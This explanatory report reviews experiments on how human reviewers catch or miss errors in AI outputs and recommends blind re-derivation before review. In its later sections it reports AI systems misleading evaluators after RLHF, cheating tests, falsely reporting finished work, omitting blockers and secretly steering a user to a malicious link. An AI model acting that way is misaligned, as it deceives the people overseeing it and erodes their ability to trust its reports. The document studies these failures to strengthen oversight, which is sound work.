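The pull would also have to be very strong to hide a tenfold error from a reviewer with a clear expectation. With the same estimate and tolerance, an output of 1,000 would pass only if the weight were at least 0.94. Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment allows a rough comparison. Seeing the adviser's figure first reduced the average distance between that figure and people's "independent" guesses from 172 years to 96, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.44. The median distances give a weight of about 0.64, at which the reviewer in the model would flag any output above about 239.

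People may judge large numbers by ratios instead of differences. Suppose seeing the output shifts the reviewer's estimate by ratio too, and the reviewer flags any output more than 1.5 times that anchored estimate. A tenfold error would then pass if the weight on the output were about 0.82 or more. That weight is easier to reach, but still higher than either figure from Koehler and Beauregard's experiment.

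Anchoring matters much more when the reviewer's expectation is vague. Suppose the tolerance is 500 instead of 50. Without anchoring, the reviewer would flag anything above 600 and catch the tenfold error. With an anchoring weight of 0.5, the threshold rises to 1,100 and the reviewer misses the error. If Egidi and Hasson are right about confidence, an unsure reviewer is likely both to have a wide tolerance and to be pulled more strongly towards the output.

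The model also assumes that the reviewer compares the answer with their own estimate. The students who accepted a false price from an altered calculator may never have formed an estimate that the price could distort. A reviewer who doesn't compare the answer with anything can miss an error of any size, even without anchoring.

### Why a reviewer might fix the typo and approve the total

Small errors can be easier to catch than large ones if reviewers use a different check to find them. Local checks catch small slips, but they miss a wrong premise that the output follows consistently. Often, reviewers can catch a plausible but badly wrong answer only by comparing it with their own independent expectation, and seeing the output first weakens that expectation. This explanation combines separate findings, and none of the experiments described here tested it as a whole.

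In the clinic note, for example, a reviewer can correct a misspelling without knowing what the service should cost. The £400 visit price is harder to catch because it is consistent with the rest of the note. The reviewer has to check the request again or notice that the £2,400,000 total is too high. But reading the note has already made that total seem more normal, so the reviewer fixes the misspelling and approves a total that is ten times too high.

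This explanation fits Shafto's finding that proofreaders corrected 76% of misspellings but only 39% of meaning errors. It also allows for large errors that people find more easily, such as an extra zero in the total or biased randomisation in a clinical trial, because simple arithmetic or a familiar rule is enough to reveal them.

Anchoring may not be needed to explain why reviewers miss wrong premises. They may simply never look back at the request or make an estimate. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every reviewer the same wrong answer to a question that people can estimate but can't calculate exactly. One group would review the answer as usual. Another would write down an estimate before seeing the answer, and a third would see the answer first and then write down the estimate they would have made without it.

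If anchoring matters, reviewers who estimate the answer before seeing the AI's output should catch more errors than reviewers who estimate it afterwards. If both groups do equally well, and better than reviewers who make no estimate, then the main problem is that reviewers don't usually make one, and the anchoring explanation is wrong.

Other results would also count against the explanation. Correcting a misspelling requires no estimate of the answer, so seeing the output first should not make misspellings harder to find. If it reduced detection of misspellings and wrong premises equally, a general loss of attention would be a better explanation. Reviewers should also catch the extra zero more often than the wrong visit price, even though both produce the same total. If they caught the two equally often, an error's consistency would not be what hides it.

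The most direct test would vary only the size of a consistent error. Researchers could give each reviewer a clinic note based on £80, £400 or £4,000 per visit, with all later figures adjusted to match. If the explanation is right, reviewers should catch the £4,000 error most often and the £80 error least often. If they missed the £4,000 error more often than the £80 error, large size would itself make an error harder to see, which neither anchoring nor the limits of local checks could explain.

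## How well do people catch errors in AI outputs?

People who check AI outputs catch most simple copying errors, but they miss many errors that depend on a rule they don't fully understand. Professionals also often give up a correct answer when an AI system suggests a wrong one, especially if the wrong answer seems to be supported by a source. Researchers have varied the kind of error, the label on the work and the reviewer's experience, but none of the experiments described here varied only the size of the error.

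In several of these experiments, the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves and told participants that an AI system had produced them. They did this to control exactly which errors each person saw. The results show how people respond to work they believe an AI produced, but not how hard it is to catch the errors today's models make.

### Checking figures copied from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with the AI's figure for one year and one category of emissions, which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect. Every screen showed the rules for a correct figure. For example, it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

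| Fault in the AI's figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules | 31% |

A number from the wrong year still appears in the table, so participants can't catch the error just by checking that the number is there. They also have to check its row and column. They did this almost as well as they caught incorrect digits, which suggests that comparing two places is not very hard when both are on the same screen and the reviewer knows where to look.

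The rule errors were much harder to catch. Participants caught 31% of them, but would have caught half by guessing, which means that the wrong figures misled them. Trust in the AI can't fully explain this, because only 21% of participants accepted the AI's figure in a table where it was right. To see that it was right, they had to know about two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. People who don't understand a rule seem to miss real errors and also see errors that aren't there.

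A number that breaks the rules is a real figure for something other than what was asked, like the set-up cost in the clinic note. It can also be far off, since one site's emissions may be a small fraction of the company's total. But Beck and colleagues grouped the errors by type, not by how far off each figure was. With only ten tables, the results for each type also depend on very few examples.

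### Errors that take effort to correct

Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures, without making them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

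A reviewer can correct a misspelling in a second, but correcting a wrong premise may mean redoing the whole analysis. If effort discourages objections, it should discourage objections to large errors the most. The experiment did not test this, since every correction took the same small amount of typing.

Two other changes made no clear difference: offering half of the participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and making the AI's first three figures all right or all wrong. People who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment did not vary scepticism, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

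### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Most of Beck and colleagues' participants had no special knowledge of emissions reports, but radiologists often failed to resist wrong suggestions even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the product seem reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

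| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the first column. If so, the gap between the two columns overstates the harm. Over a longer period, users might lose trust in a product that is wrong on 30% of images.

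Training in how to judge AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

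Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. The first group chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, and the second 76.1%. These figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and only three of the second group's cases had wrong recommendations. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it reached the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

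NEJM Clinician describes the inserted errors as clinically significant, which makes them gross errors in the sense used here. The trial had no comparison group with minor errors, so it shows that trained doctors can miss serious errors, but not that they would have caught trivial ones more often.

### Sources and explanations can make a wrong answer convincing

AI systems often give reasons or cite sources, which should help reviewers check their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that answers medical questions and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. On each one, they answered first, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported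 that answer, and could then change their own.

CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Whether they resisted CORA's errors depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
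| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive. CORA's errors may have been more plausible on the questions where a source seemed to support them. A physician who already found the answer convincing may also have read the source more generously. The result still shows a weakness of checking citations, because a source can support every sentence of an answer and have little to do with the patient in the question.

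Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared ways of presenting an AI's judgement by asking 95 people, 47 of them trained tutors, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praising a specific effort, for example, is more effective than saying "Good job". The AI was right on 80% of the items. Participants saw only its verdict on some items and also saw a written explanation on others.

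*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues measured it as the share of people's judgements that were wrong on items where the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Tutors wrong | Other participants wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI judgement | 52% | 54% |
| The AI's verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| The verdict with a written explanation | 75% | 80% |

These items were hard to judge, and people got about half of them wrong even without the AI. The AI's verdict therefore accounts for only about 14 percentage points of the tutors' 66% error rate. It raised the other participants' error rate by about 22 points. Across the whole experiment, written explanations increased overreliance further, while highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message had no significant effect.

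### What the label "AI" changes

These experiments can't show whether people would have treated the same errors differently if a colleague had made them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2.

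Each teacher then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Fair grade | Fault in the 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Three points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Three points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

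When the grade was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had. Goulas et al. estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the "colleague" label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient.

The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even with a colleague's grade and a list that made the answer almost obvious, they ended up well over a point from the fair grade. Some may have had other reasons for their grades, since several wrote that teachers should consider a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life. Teachers also ended up further from the fair grade when the 5 was too generous than when it was too harsh by the same amount, perhaps because they found it easier to raise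 a grade than to lower it.

Programmers seem to look longer at code that carries an AI label. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given part with its label, and others saw it without. Participants spent more time looking at labelled code, up to 60% more when it was complex. The typical distance their eyes moved between the points where they paused did not change, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that participants read the labelled code no more thoroughly.

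Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but that is a correlation. More promisingly, 14 of the 32 participants used the instruction in their review, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. A reviewer needs to make that comparison to notice that the code solves the wrong problem.

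### When an AI writes the first review

Reviewers also use AI systems to find errors in other people's work. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave 29 developers programs with planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers completed 72 reviews, some without help and others starting from a review written by ChatGPT (GPT-4).

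Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more low-severity issues than those who worked alone, but not more high-severity ones. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and focused on the parts of the code it had mentioned. They did not save time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

A larger share of the problems the developers found were minor, but they did not find significantly fewer serious ones. With 72 reviews, though, the experiment could have missed a modest drop. A reviewer who looks mainly where the AI points will also depend on the AI to catch problems elsewhere.

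GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might point out more of the serious problems. For example, GPT-5.5 found up to 71 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers. Khojah and colleagues' later experiment adds evidence about how programmers divide their attention, but it doesn't show whether a better AI review would help them find more of the serious bugs.

### Training a model to win approval

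AI outputs may hide large errors better than human work does, partly because of how companies train the models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve a wrong answer because it looks right, training rewards the model for similar answers.

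A made-up example shows how this could make reviewers less effective without any change in their skill. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 well-disguised ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the disguised ones, or 60% overall. If training removes the errors that reviewers catch, 10 obvious errors and 70 disguised ones remain. The same reviewers would catch 9 of the obvious errors and 21 of the disguised ones. The model would make fewer errors, but the reviewers' detection rate would fall from 60% to 37.5%.

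Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found evidence of this effect. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. In one task, 35 evaluators saw the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long text, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues trained the model for the question task in two ways, one rewarding arguments that would persuade people on that task and the other based on users' general preferences between chatbot answers.

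| Task and training | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after | Increase in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. After the task-specific training, evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

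The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed in other cases. Checking the parts individually would be least useful against errors like these, because each part looks sound.

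Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had little time. For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program instead of using human judgements. They chose this stand-in after seeing that their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. They also did not classify the errors by size. If people already notice absurdly large figures, training a model for human approval should remove those first and leave the large errors that look plausible.

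Later models still produce misleading work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The paper also cites convincing but false mathematical proofs, and unfinished work that models presented as better than it was. A false report of success is a large error even if the code is tidy. But these figures don't measure how often people believe the models, so they don't repeat Wen and colleagues' result.

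### Unfamiliar and shared errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones for other reasons too. Their paper reports no experiment and is about AI systems that do research on AI safety, but most of its reasoning would apply to other complex work.

One reason is that AI systems may make what the paper calls "alien mistakes", which a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer would therefore not look for. Suppose an AI system sets up a test of whether another model behaves deceptively, and saves it in a file named "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer might approve the name because it is clear and tidy, yet that one short name could make the whole test worthless.

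Unfamiliar errors could also be easier to catch than human-looking ones if they are as strange as the 114-year-old grandmother in the calculator example. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for errors that have unusual causes but look ordinary.

They also argue that AI outputs are more likely to share errors, because many of them come from the same model or from models with similar training. This makes asking again and comparing the answers a weaker check. If three analysts each have a 10% chance of misreading a request, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three misread it is one in a thousand. If three copies of a model each have the same 10% chance, but tend to misread it for the same reason, the chance that all three do could be close to one in ten. A manager who received the same £2,400,000 estimate from all three copies would be more confident in it, even though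 the second and third estimates added little evidence.

### Obstacles that the output leaves out

Some of the most damaging errors are omissions, which leave nothing in the output for a reviewer to notice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour as "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI has added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

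Suppose the manager's request for the clinic note had referred to a file with the price of a visit, and the model could not open the file. A good assistant would say so. If the model instead guessed £400 and didn't mention the problem, its note would look exactly like one based on the real price. The reviewer could find the error only by opening the file or by having some idea of what a visit costs.

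### Rare errors

Reviewers may also miss errors because they see so few of them. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This *low-prevalence effect* is a concern in airport security, where almost no bags contain weapons.

False alarms help explain why rarity could have this effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong outputs and mistakenly objects to 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer will make 400 justified objections and 50 mistaken ones. If only ten are wrong, the reviewer will make eight justified objections and 99 mistaken ones. A reviewer who learns that more than nine in ten of their objections are mistaken has good reason to object less, and will then miss more errors.

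Errors were far more common in the experiments on AI output than they would be in the output of a good model. The AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, in half of the cases for one group of doctors in Pakistan, in 30% of the later mammograms and on 20% of the items about praise. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reviewing AI output, people would catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments.

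People adjust their trust to how often an AI errs, at least when they can see its record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten drawing tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They offered 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Beck and colleagues found no such effect of early errors on how well people checked later figures, perhaps because participants knew about an early error only if they had caught it. Neither experiment tested errors as rare as one in a hundred.

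Rarity could also help explain why a reviewer would catch small errors and miss large ones. If a model's drafts often contain awkward sentences but almost never a false premise, the reviewer gets regular practice at finding awkward sentences and hardly any at finding false premises. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied how often small and large errors occurred.

### Where AI output is easier to check

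Some AI output is easier to check than most human work, because the reviewer can test it instead of just reading it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where success is clear, from *fuzzy* ones, such as judging what a research paper implies, where experts may disagree. A program that fails a good test is wrong, even if it reads well. Wen and colleagues scored their evaluators' verdicts on programs against the results of the dataset's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem and were written without time pressure.

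A test catches a gross error only if it checks the output against the right expectation. For the clinic's costs, the test has to compare the price of a visit with the price given in the request, not just check the multiplication.

Some reviewers also distrust AI output too much. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the trained tutors relied less on wrong AI judgements than the other participants, but they also overruled more of the correct ones. With the AI's help, the tutors were right on 70% to 73% of the items, depending on how the judgements were shown, compared with 74% to 77% for the others. Both groups would have done better by accepting every judgement, since the AI was right 80% of the time. The dermatology physicians likewise kept their own wrong answer in about 36% of the cases where CORA had the right one.

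Advice to be more sceptical could therefore replace missed errors with false alarms. It would help in Beck and colleagues' task, because the sceptics gained more accuracy by catching extra errors than they lost through extra false alarms. But more than half of the scored figures in that task were wrong. When an AI is nearly always right, the same degree of scepticism would produce mostly false alarms.

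### Has anyone varied only the size of an AI error?

None of these experiments varied the size of the error. Goulas and colleagues used a three-point error for every teacher, and they list error size among the things future experiments could vary. Beck and colleagues compared types of error, and Anthis and colleagues varied how often the AI failed and whether it failed on easy or hard tasks. The trial in Pakistan and the mammogram experiment compared good advice with bad advice, without grading how bad it was.

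The closest evidence is LaCour and colleagues' work with altered calculators, where people noticed larger errors more often than smaller ones. Unlike an AI model, a calculator can't give reasons for its answers. A written explanation might make a large error seem as reasonable as a small one, or it might give the reviewer more chances to notice the error.

A small change to Goulas and colleagues' design would provide a direct test. Every teacher would see the same exercise, worth 8 out of 10, with a grade they believed came from an AI. The grade would be 7 for one group, 5 for another and 1 for a third. The researchers would need to count how many teachers rejected the grade, as well as measure how far the teachers' own grades were from 8. A teacher who leaves a 1 unchanged and a teacher who leaves a 7 unchanged have both missed the error, but the first is seven points away and the second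 only one.

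## Does working out the answer first restore detection of large errors?

Working out the answer first probably helps reviewers catch some large errors, but the measured benefit is modest, and none of the experiments described here compared large errors with small ones. People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's usually accept fewer of its mistakes, though they may also reject more of its correct answers. Older professions have similar practices, and the simplest of these, typing data in twice, has the best evidence behind it.

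### A blind review, step by step

Blind re-derivation can be a full second solution, but a rough one is often enough:

1. Read only the original request.
2. Write down how to get the answer, a rough answer, and the range of values that would be acceptable.
3. Open the output and compare its premises with the request: which question it answers, what it counts and which inputs it uses.
4. Compare the main figure with the written range.
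5. Explain any gap before changing either answer.
6. Check the details, such as the arithmetic and the spelling.

Reviewers should write their estimate down, because the students in Koehler and Beauregard's study could not recover an independent guess once they had seen someone else's. Reviewers can do this while the AI is still working, before there is any output to see.

The rough answer doesn't have to be very accurate to catch large errors. Suppose a reviewer's estimates are always within a factor of *k* of the right answer, and the reviewer accepts any output within the same factor of the estimate. Correct outputs always pass. A wrong output can pass only if it is within a factor of *k*² of the right answer, because the estimate may be *k* times too high and the output *k* times higher again. If *k* is 3, the limit is 9, so a tenfold error never passes.

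In the clinic example, the reviewer reads that 2,000 patients make three visits a year at £40 each. The reviewer rounds the price up to £50 and gets 2,000 × 3 × £50 = £300,000. Rounding makes this estimate a quarter too high, so the reviewer might accept anything from £200,000 to £350,000.

| Fault in the note | Compared with the rough £300,000 | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| £400 per visit, giving £2,400,000 | Eight times as high | Comparing premises, and again when comparing figures |
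| Extra zero in the total, giving £2,400,000 | Eight times as high | Comparing figures |
| Total of £244,000 | Inside the range | Checking the arithmetic |
| Set-up cost of £250,000 instead of the yearly cost | Inside the range | Comparing premises |
| Misspelling | No effect on the figure | Checking the spelling |

A reviewer who looked at the total first would find the £250,000 set-up cost well within the range and might stop checking. Comparing the premises behind the two figures first would show that the note lists building work and equipment, while the reviewer's method multiplies patients, visits and price.

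Working out the answer first helps only if the reviewer starts from the manager's request. Suppose the note opens by describing its task as estimating the cost of setting up a service for 2,000 patients. A reviewer who takes the question from that sentence will also estimate building work and equipment, get about £250,000, and approve the note with more confidence than before.

A gap between the two answers doesn't show which of them is wrong, so the reviewer needs to explain the whole gap. Here, the £400 price makes the note's total ten times too high and the rounding makes the estimate 25% too high, so the total is eight times the estimate. The first officer of the Emirates flight at Melbourne corrected the flight plan without looking for such an explanation.

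### Experiments on who answers first

Several experiments have compared people who answer before seeing an AI's advice with people who see the advice first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the assessment and could change their minds.

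| Measure | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The radiologists who decided first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did four percentage points better than the others, but there were so few participants that chance could easily explain the difference. Because the AI was usually right, their overall accuracy was no higher.

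The order of work made less difference for the most serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that would need immediate treatment, 67% of diagnoses in the AI-first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the group that answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and so anchored less on the AI to begin with. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, answering before seeing the AI's output may help most with problems that reviewers don't already treat as dangerous.

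Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace its highest-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

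This error is close to a wrong premise, because the suggestion followed sensibly from the AI's list and a participant could find the error only by comparing the list with the picture. On these questions, people without AI picked the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of making people think before they used the AI's advice. One group had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. Together, these groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is more than three times the 8% but still far below what people managed with no AI.

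The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer is what helped. Having time to think may be enough. LaCour and colleagues' four-second wait for a calculator had no effect, but 30 seconds gives people much more time to look at a picture and form an opinion.

The extra thinking made little difference to accuracy across all the questions, which was 57% with these designs and 56% with immediate advice. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they probably did a little worse when it was right. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that let its staff choose might end up with a less protective one.

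### Wrong verdicts and second opinions

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order of work with errors as large as the task allowed. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases after reading witness testimony. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

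The AI's wrong rating made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own. Part of this difference follows from the design, because a rating can't influence people who haven't seen it yet. Both groups had read the testimony before they saw the rating, so the people who saw it first already had enough information to form an opinion, but nobody had yet asked them to state one.

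Agudo and colleagues modelled the experiment on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it, without first recording a view of their own. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Many people who review AI outputs at work are likewise shown a finished answer and asked to approve it.

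Other experiments on criminal justice have had mixed results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and found that people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Fogliato and colleagues call that improvement marginal, and report that they found no anchoring and no difference in performance in an earlier experiment with a similar design.

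Answering first may even be a disadvantage when the AI is very good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, and this difference was significant.

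In this trial, Everett and colleagues measured how well doctors did with an AI that scored 87% alone. They did not plant errors in the AI's answers or measure how often doctors caught its mistakes. The trial therefore provides evidence about the downside of working alone first, but little about whether it protects doctors from a wrong answer. After consulting the AI as a second opinion, doctors improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

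In the trial, the AI was also more likely to repeat the doctors' diagnoses when it saw them before answering. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered before seeing them. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A reviewer who wants an independent comparison should therefore not give the model their estimate.

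### Breaking the question into parts

Reviewers who can't answer a whole question may still be able to answer parts of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared asking people subquestions with showing them the AI's two most likely answers and its reasons for each. They used questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, with topics ranging from long reading passages to graduate-level science. In the subquestion group, the model divided each question into parts, people answered the parts on which its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

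| Help given | Right when the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Right when the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subquestions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two answers helped a great deal when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, neither kind of help made a significant difference, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. On these questions, people who saw the two answers still adopted one of them 61% of the time.

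The experiment is an imperfect test of blind work. Xu and colleagues state in their analysis that people in the subquestion group did not see the model's answers, but they describe an interface that shows a proposed answer beside every part. The percentages for subquestions also measure the final answer, which the model assembled, so a person's correct contribution could have been lost.

Dividing a question into subquestions helped when it contained several facts that people could look up separately. On 20 such questions, the majority vote of the subquestion group was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people working alone and 30% for the AI. The gain over people working alone was larger on 16 questions about long stories (62.5% compared with 37.5%), but the AI answered nearly all of those subquestions.

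The method failed completely on 17 questions that asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. A majority of people working alone got nine of these right, but the subquestion group got none. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model divided the question about this conversation into ten parts about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. None of the parts covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even people who answered all ten correctly would have answered the wrong question. The reviewer of the clinic note who starts from the model's description of its task also answers the wrong question.

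### How often people give up a right answer

A first answer protects a reviewer only if the reviewer sticks to it when it is right. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, which the organisers recorded without saying whether it was right. The team then saw answers from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. Only the final answer counted.

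Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. Using the AI systems raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%, so they were not simply ignoring the advice.

The 1.7% figure overstates people's resistance because it covers every question a team first got right, including those where both AI systems were also right and could not have misled anyone. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they abandoned their right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. No team in the tournaments saw the AI answers first, so we can't tell from the results how much answering first helped.

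In about half of the decisions, teams had no first answer or weren't confident in it. They then adopted an AI system's answer 96.3% of the time, and it was right in 73.4% of these cases. Trying to answer first therefore gives little protection to people who end up with nothing to compare the output with.

### Typing the same data twice

In *double data entry*, two people separately type the same paper forms into a computer, which lists every place where their entries differ. A third person may then settle the differences, according to *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. The second typist enters the data without seeing the first one's work, rather than checking it.

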